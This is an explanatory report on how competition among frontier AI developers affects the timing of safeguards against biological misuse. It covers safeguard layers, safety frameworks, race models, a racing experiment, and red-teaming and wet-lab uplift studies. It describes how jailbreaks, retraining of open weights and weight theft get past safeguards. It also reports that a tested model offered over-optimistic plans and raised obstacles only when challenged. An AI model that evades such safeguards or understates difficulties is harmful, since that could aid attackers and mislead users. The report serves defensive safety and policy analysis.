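# Competition between AI developers and the timing of safeguards against biological misuse

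## What are AI developers trying to prevent, and what has to be ready before release?

Biological misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to help make, obtain or release a biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, expect future models to make such misuse easier, and each must decide how long to hold a model back while it builds and tests protections. In early September 2026, the Financial Times reported that the frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were hurrying to prepare for models that might help users create novel viruses or bioweapons. According to OODA Loop's digest of the report, *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, the companies were stepping up tests of biological risk and tightening access, while hoping that the same models would speed up drug discovery and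 help prevent pandemics.

Behind the hurry lay a growing belief among executives and biosecurity experts that biology would be the next field, after cybersecurity, to need protection from more powerful models. One AI safety expert warned of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", a phrase that Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) traced to an Anthropic model able to find weaknesses in most software. Biology is the harder field to test. A developer can measure hacking skill inside a computer, whereas a test of biological skill sooner or later needs a laboratory. No AI-enabled attack on the feared scale has taken place, which is one reason why informed people still disagree about how worried to be, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

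Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. All three sell access to their strongest models but don't release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They compete with Meta and with xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The companies also see biology as both a market and a public good. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), for example, describes a Google DeepMind programme to help governments and researchers detect and respond to biological threats. Several developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes shared safety guidance.

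### Uplift for novices and for skilled teams

Uplift is the extra success a person gains from an AI system over what they could do with other tools, such as a search engine. It therefore depends on the comparison as much as on the model. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its most demanding biological threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these years are fixed, a rival's new model never becomes part of the baseline. A company therefore cannot argue that its own model falls below the threshold because a competitor already offers the same help.

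Developers have designed most safeguards so far around the case of a novice who uses a model to reproduce a known weapon. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. There are a great many such people, and they lack practical skill more than published facts. If a model supplied that skill, attacks could become more frequent even without any new weapon. Laboratories and sensitive materials remain hard to get, but OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) that these barriers "are not absolute". Wet-lab studies observe novices working in real laboratories to test how far good advice from a model leads to success in experiments.

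A skilled team that wants to design a new biological weapon needs different help. Anthropic considers a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would now have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold when it can replace that specialist in developing weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. Far fewer people could run such a programme, but society would have few defences ready against the weapons it made.

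Some of the design ability already exists in benign form. Scientists used Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained on genetic sequences, to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and many of the viruses they made were viable. Richard Moulange called the work "a step change" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Building engineered biological agents from AI designs is still not trivial, according to NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, though the technical barriers keep falling. General-purpose models may lower these barriers faster by running specialised tools for users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes AI agents that coordinate several such tools, from experimental planning to laboratory automation.

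A developer cannot simply remove dangerous biology from a model, because medicine uses the same knowledge. Designing a vaccine requires understanding how a pathogen infects people and how the immune system recognises it. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told the Financial Times that the information behind a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine" (quoted by OODA Loop). Every safeguard therefore risks over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests.

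OpenAI trains its models to give most users high-level insight into dual-use topics such as virology, but to withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. This is a sensible safeguard against novices, but it does less to stop a team of trained biologists, who may need only the high-level insight.

### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse of a model harder. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards by whether they limit what the model can do, shape how it responds, detect and stop dangerous use, control who has access, or strengthen defences elsewhere in society, such as the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Developers have reason to combine safeguards because each one is imperfect. If their failures are independent, a request that gets past one will probably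 be stopped by another. However, two safeguards built from the same list of dangerous topics may well miss the same requests.

Filtering training data removes dangerous material, such as detailed work on weapons, before the model learns from it. The protection is part of the model, so it remains if someone steals or downloads the weights. But it is hard to find all such material without damaging the model's useful knowledge of biology, and a model can sometimes use harmless sources to infer what was removed, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

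The next safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers show it examples of requests it should decline, or reward the responses that human raters or another AI system prefer. This training changes the model's behaviour but doesn't remove its knowledge, which is why adversarial prompts (jailbreaks) sometimes work. The safeguard is weaker still in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model's behaviour.

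Classifiers are separate models that read prompts or answers and block those they rate as dangerous. In the design Anthropic (2026) set out in October 2024, the classifier updates its score while the answer is being written, so it can cut the answer off partway. Classifiers add some delay, and strict ones also block legitimate scientific questions.

Developers monitor accounts for patterns over time that no single message would reveal. Anthropic planned to have a small, cheap model scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. OpenAI also uses human reviewers, who can suspend an account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported bioweapons development. Such cases show that monitoring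 detects some suspicious use, but they give little indication of how much it misses or what the account holders intended.

Trusted access gives vetted users, such as biologists at known institutions, a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic described two criteria for vetting a partner, its trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. OpenAI applies trust-based access to a life-science model documented in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Trusted access reduces the burden of strict default restrictions on legitimate users, but it adds paperwork for researchers, and vetting could approve the wrong person.

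Securing the weights protects the model from theft. A thief with a copy could run it without classifiers, monitoring or access checks. Anthropic's planned controls included fake weights as a trap for intruders and temporary access that more than one person must authorise.

### What has to be ready, and when

Filtering has to come first because it works on the training data. A developer who decides after training that the model has learned too much must retrain it, at great expense, or try unlearning, an experimental technique for removing selected knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum describes unlearning as reversible with modest effort. Developers must secure the model's weights almost as early, because the weights can be stolen as soon as training produces a capable model, whether or not the company ever sells it, and no later measure can retrieve a stolen copy.

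Refusals, classifiers and at least basic monitoring have to work on the day of launch, because a classifier added a month later can't block the answers the model has already given. These safeguards also need testing, preferably by outsiders, and the testing can reveal faults close to the release date. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026), gives an unusually exact timetable of one such case.

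SecureBio received versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of a set of hazardous requests about DNA synthesis, where earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. An updated version refused all of them with the classifiers off, and every version did so with the full production safeguards on. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

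So even without the repair, the public would still have had the classifiers as protection against the fault. The repair mattered because classifiers can fail and a developer may turn them off for trusted users. OpenAI could correct the refusals within weeks, but it could not have corrected a fault in the training data that quickly.

Other measures can come after launch. Developers retrain classifiers as they learn of new attacks, extend monitoring as patterns emerge, and open trusted access once they have a way to vet applicants. They can also admit verified researchers first and the public later, which the Frontier Model Forum calls staged deployment. These measures require the developer to keep control of the model. A developer that publishes the weights can't add a classifier or close an account for people who run their own copies, so it has to rely on safeguards built into the model during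 training.

### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

Developers decide when a model needs stronger safeguards by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger those safeguards. A safety framework is the published policy that links thresholds to safeguards. Developers set thresholds in advance because a company that waited for the test results, with a launch date near, would find it easy to choose a threshold just above its own model's abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists among the shared elements a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before the safeguards are ready.

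A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology when it can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. OpenAI then requires strong security during development and, before deployment, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By severe harm it means an outcome that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

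The word "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same biological rating for GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol.

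AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic first applied in May 2025 to a model that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, security controls, and continual testing for weaknesses, including rewards for outsiders who report them. In the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least this strong for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make such weapons.

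OpenAI and Anthropic make different commitments on novel weapons. OpenAI has a second threshold, Critical, for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process without human intervention. If a model reaches it, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection and response. It does not promise to stop at that threshold regardless of what others do.

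These are largely promises that the companies make to themselves and can rewrite. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and issued nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026. The current version includes competitor clauses, which make some of its requirements depend on what rivals do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026. Revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but it means that the same company writes the rules for delaying a release and decides whether to delay.

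OpenAI acknowledges that holding back a High model "can mean delaying a release, limiting who can use the model", or turning off features, even if that disappoints users. A developer that waits loses revenue and perhaps customers to a rival that does not, and biologists go without a tool they could have used. If the developer releases the model too early, it keeps the revenue, but most of the added danger falls on people who had no say.

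## Why would competition delay safeguards, and when could it speed them up?

A developer that waits until its safeguards are ready bears the full loss from the delay, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the smaller chance of an attack. The risk from going ahead without safeguards is what economists call a negative externality, a harm that a business causes but does not pay for. Among competitors, this creates a collective action problem in which all of them might prefer that everyone wait, yet each does better by going ahead.

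In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest expected severity. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from such racing within five years at 16.6% if organisations and governments carried on as they were. These estimates are opinions that nobody can yet check against events. The experts also held developers and governments most responsible for AI risks, but judged users and the general public most exposed to them.

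Some safeguards keep costing money after a model launches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that biological classifiers accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some of the company's models. He feared that companies would one day remove them to save money. Competition can therefore weaken existing safeguards as well as delay new ones.

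### A two-company example

In an invented example, companies A and B have each trained a model whose biological safeguards need another three months of work. The numbers below are each company's profit minus its own expected losses from accidents and scandals. If both companies wait, each gets 6. If both rush, they share the same market but run a greater risk of scandal, and each gets 3. If only one rushes, it takes customers from the other and gets 8, while the company that waited gets 1.

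| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B waits, A gets 8 by rushing and 6 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing and 1 by waiting. Rushing is better by 2 either way, so A rushes. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 6 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or misjudges the danger.

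Now suppose that releasing without safeguards carries a penalty of 3. Rushing then gives A 5 if B waits and 0 if B rushes, while waiting still gives A 6 and 1, so A does better by waiting whatever B does. Any penalty above 2 has the same effect, provided companies expect it to be enforced. A fine of 10 with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement is an expected penalty of only 1, and both companies would still rush. The penalty must also apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A waits, B rushes, and A gets 1.

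The example overstates the companies' incentive to agree to wait. Both lose when both rush, so each has a selfish reason to want a rule that binds them both. But if nearly all the harm fell on outsiders, each might get 6 even when both rushed. Neither would then gain from an agreement to wait, and only outsiders would have a reason to ask for one.

### Where a penalty could come from

Liability is the most direct source, because a court could order a developer to pay the victims of an attack that its model assisted. Amodei supports this where a company has failed to take reasonable care, but he wants regulation as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticises the AI industry, agrees. He calls liability vital but says that "it cannot do the job on its own" (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Liability is not enough for biological misuse because the damage from a pandemic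 could exceed everything a developer owns, and beyond that point a larger disaster would cost the company nothing more. Victims would also have to show that a particular AI system had helped the attacker, perhaps years after the event.

Customers might punish a company by leaving it after a public scandal, but they have less reason to leave before one. A bank that buys a more reliable model benefits directly, whereas a biological classifier mostly protects people other than the buyer, who may notice it only when it blocks a legitimate question.

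Staff have more leverage because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left in 2026, partly from doubt that the company's existence made the world better. But Zarkesh writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that few people leave Anthropic. This suggests that departures have so far done the company little harm.

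A law comes closest to the penalty in the example because it can set a penalty in advance and apply it to every developer in its territory. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that nothing required companies to keep their classifiers.

### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Real developers can do more than wait or rush. For example, they can cut a week of testing or launch with a weaker classifier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each decides how cautious to be. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability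 s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering its safety adds ε to the probability of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety.

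The danger therefore grows with the number of teams and with their enmity. Each extra team makes every other team less likely to win, so each has less to lose by taking a risk. The danger shrinks as μ grows, because differences in skill then become too large for a team to make up by skimping on precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
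|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams can be more dangerous when they know where they stand. A team that knows it is weak will take more risk, while one that doesn't know its position cannot tell whether a risk is worth taking. The extra risk becomes dangerous when all the teams happen to be weak, since one of them must win.

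If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If the leader took more precautions than that, the runner-up would think it worth the risk to lower its own safety far enough to overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1, it can be completely safe without being overtaken.

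In this model, ignorance is never less safe than knowledge, but full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge when μ and e are both low. Frontier developers are probably closer to full knowledge than to partial knowledge, because they can test each other's models on the day of release.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a similar result about the number of competitors. It presents an economic model of firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they move some of it from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers and commitment devices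 (arrangements that penalize a firm for breaking its own promise) can reduce the risk in some conditions.

### Where the race model fits biology badly

The race that Armstrong and colleagues describe ends when one team wins. Frontier developers instead release one model after another and share the market, so a company that waits six weeks loses some sales but can compete again with its next model. Competing repeatedly makes it easier for companies to keep holding back. In the two-company example, suppose that each company waits until the other rushes, then rushes at every later release. A company that rushes now gains 2 but loses 3 at each later release. Waiting is then worthwhile for any company that values profit from its next release at least 40% as much as profit from this one. A company that expects the present race to decide the whole competition values the next release less than that,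 so it will rush.

In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster. For biological misuse, the runner-up's AI can be dangerous too, because an attacker can use any capable AI with weak safeguards, whether or not it comes from the leading company.

The race model also treats a disaster as a total loss for the team that causes it. A company whose AI model helped in an attack might survive, and most of the victims would be outsiders, so its incentive to take precautions could be weaker than the formulas imply. But the race model also assumes that any added safety slows a team down. A developer can build much of a classifier while the main AI model is still training, so some safeguards add almost no delay if the company starts early enough.

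The warning about knowledge concerns what teams know about their rivals' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues did not study what happens when teams can check each other's precautions. In the repeated example, waiting depends on being able to see whether the other company waited. So a developer that reveals how close its next model is may push its rivals to hurry, but showing that it has finished its safeguards, and held the model back for them, may give rivals a reason to do the same.

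### A race between volunteers

Formal models show what rational teams would do under the models' assumptions. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 volunteers online, paired them, and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. They analysed the choices of 338 of the volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026.

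In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, which the players shared if they tied.

Only winners risked a setback, which could wipe out their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

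Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and the predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds after the first, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. A separate test of each player's appetite for risk did not predict who would choose Unsafe. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe in 64% of rounds. It differed from each of the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

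The paper reports that players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but this is thin support for its title. The result comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance. In their fullest analysis, each extra step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34% if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

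A rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a different analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as cause and effect.

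The experiment is only weak evidence about how companies would behave. The volunteers were anonymous, played for about twenty minutes and could earn a bonus of at most £5. A developer takes months over a release, involves lawyers, safety staff and a board, and has its reputation and far more money at stake. With these differences, it is unclear whether companies would respond to a rival more or less strongly than the volunteers did.

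Every volunteer in the experiment had a rival, so it also cannot show whether people take more risks with a competitor than without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the victims of a biological attack would be outsiders. The results make it plausible that people in a race copy each other's risks, but they cannot be used to estimate how many weeks of testing a developer might cut because of a rival's launch.

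Copying can also favour safety. In the experiment, players were more likely to switch from Unsafe to Safe when their rival had just chosen Safe.

### The race to the top

Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy on the hope that competition can improve safety. He accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety to keep up with the others. But he argues that a successful company can start a "race to the top" by showing that careful development is possible and making rivals want to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one.

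Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail among the ways one company's responsible practices can influence others. Many people join Anthropic because they know it for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

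Publishing safety methods works differently, by making safeguards easier for every company to adopt. In the two-company example, suppose a published classifier design shortens the wait and so cuts the advantage of rushing from 2 to 1. Any penalty above 1 would then make both companies wait. Amodei suggested in January that it may make sense for companies to share ways of making classifiers more efficient. Publishing methods may be the most promising channel for biology, since it works even on a rival that doesn't care about looking responsible. Customer demand is likely to be the weakest, because customers gain little themselves from a biological safeguard.

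Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has to build some of the most capable models to pull its rivals towards better practices, and that this also pushes those rivals to develop AI faster. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks the benefit doesn't justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety far too low.

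Much depends on how far ahead a company must be for the strategy to work. Amodei says that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race so hard for first place. But Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included in a list of complaints against the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this remark better.

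Replying to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its strong biological safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported two more such decisions, to hold back the Mythos model for four months and to turn away firms under Chinese control. Mowshowitz agrees that such choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes pay for safety, but they don't show that its rivals followed, which a race to the top requires.

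Zarkesh describes how the strategy can weaken safety inside the company that pursues it. Employees who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes safety compromises easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it seemed to take for Anthropic to risk falling behind. This is one former employee's view, but people acting in good faith could reason the same way at any company that thought itself the safest.

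Anthropic's commercial success adds to the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. CA23 (2026), a more sympathetic critic who writes under a pseudonym, calls Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed" in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* but grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 also expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to devote to safety. If so, the company would be close to the race model's dangerous case, in which the leader has almost no room for caution.

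Amodei no longer relies only on leading by example. In January he wrote that no single company could solve the problem of classifiers through voluntary action. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to coordinate so that they could gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

### What evidence would separate the two views

Competition could both delay safeguards and speed them up, so the dispute is largely about the size of each effect. The dates on which companies adopt safeguards are hard to interpret. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology two months later. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic's example, or the two companies' models may have reached similar levels of ability at about the same time, in which case OpenAI would have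 needed the safeguards under its own framework anyway.

Better evidence for the race to the top would be a rival adopting a biological safeguard before its own tests or any law required it, and soon after Anthropic published the method or won recruits because of it. Internal documents could show whether the published method or the competition for recruits influenced the rival's decision. It would also help to compare companies that often compete with Anthropic for researchers with companies that seldom do. If both groups adopted safeguards at the same rate, recruitment would probably not be the cause.

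Recruits' statements also need checking. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about the practice's importance. An independent researcher could ask candidates about the practice in confidence, including those who chose a different employer, and compare their answers with what they told the companies.

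Mowshowitz's view would gain support if rivals repeatedly brought launches forward or cut testing after a strong Anthropic release, and internal records showed that the release was the reason. One could then count the weeks of preparation lost. Public launch dates alone would not establish the cause, because companies also hurry for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

Seeing what happened if Anthropic lost its lead would also help test Amodei's argument, which implies that Anthropic's influence on other companies' safeguards would weaken but not disappear. If that influence hardly changed, the case for staying ahead would be much weaker, and Anthropic could slow down without giving up the good it hopes to do.

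## How can a developer tell that its next model needs stronger safeguards?

A developer has to know that a model needs stronger safeguards before it can decide whether to wait, and in biology the evidence tends to come late. A developer can ask a model hundreds of written questions within days. But to find out whether the answers help people in a laboratory, it has to recruit volunteers, equip the laboratory and give the volunteers weeks to work, and a newer model may be on sale by the time they finish.

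Cybersecurity risks are easier to test for than biological ones, because a test of hacking skill can be done entirely on computers. Trials with human participants are still slow. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, for example, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

The delay also affects governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that one participant at an expert roundtable in June 2025 noted that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

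### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments, with photographs and microscope images. SecureBio developed it with support from an industry fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The questions were meant to be impossible to answer with a web search. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the best model in the original test scored 43.8%.

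In a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) rate the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) well above the two other question sets that developers used most. Part of one set requires a model to find errors that the testers inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could read the correct version. The other set resembles a science quiz.

Even the VCT tests only how a model answers an expert's well-framed question. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer and may fail to carry out a correct one. Ho and Berg therefore treat a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score as ambiguous. By mid-2025, models had neared the maximum score on most public question sets and had outscored the experts on the VCT. Developers could still use these tests to compare models, but could seldom use them to show that a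 new model added little risk.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and test how much a model will help them. They can follow a plan through many stages, which a question set can't do, and recognize when a confident answer is wrong.

Anthropic used this method on Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as the public Claude Fable 5.1 but without the safeguards. Its September 2026 system card defines a score of 0 as no more help than a textbook or simple web search, 2 as saving an expert meaningful time, 3 as like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 as like consulting one of the world's leading experts. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. With so few reviewers, the result depends heavily on whom the company invites.

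The reviewers also found that the model offered optimistic plans and mentioned practical obstacles only when challenged. This weakness hinders novices more than specialists, who know what to challenge, so red-teaming with experts may overstate what a beginner could achieve. Red-teaming also produces only a written plan and an opinion on whether it would work.

In a related Anthropic exercise on a defensive problem, five teams had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using AI models. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the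 task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that a model can replace some scarce expertise, but there were only five teams, and all of them used the model, so the exercise doesn't show how the same people would have done without it.

### Planning studies

Planning studies compare people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet. Both groups write a plan for the same task, and graders score the plans.

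The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes Anthropic's human uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and one group used Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Of the seven developers in its table, the institute credited only Anthropic with such a trial, although OpenAI had run a planning study on its much older GPT-4. That study, with 100 participants, found at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant. Chan and colleagues describe a similar exercise by RAND that also found no significant difference.

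A planning study can show whether a model helps people find and organise information. It provides little evidence about whether they could carry out the plan, because a good plan can fail at the first step that requires manual skill.

### The wet-lab trial of 2025

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, paid for a study to fill that gap. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in February 2026 and listed the Forum and Sentinel Bio among the funders. This novice trial is therefore the study that the Forum had announced.

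Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. All participants received four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a control group with the internet alone. Participants worked individually for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

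Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once they came out. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help a novice if the safeguards failed.

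The main measure in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The paper gives the success rates.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
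| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the ends of that range, AI would have cut the success rate from 6.6% to under 2% or raised it to about 17%. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the results are too imprecise to distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

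The trial had so little statistical power because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates the trial produced, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The advantage of having AI was clearer in the smaller steps. People with AI models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That is a reasonable best guess, but it deserves less trust than the main result because the researchers devised the analysis after seeing the results.

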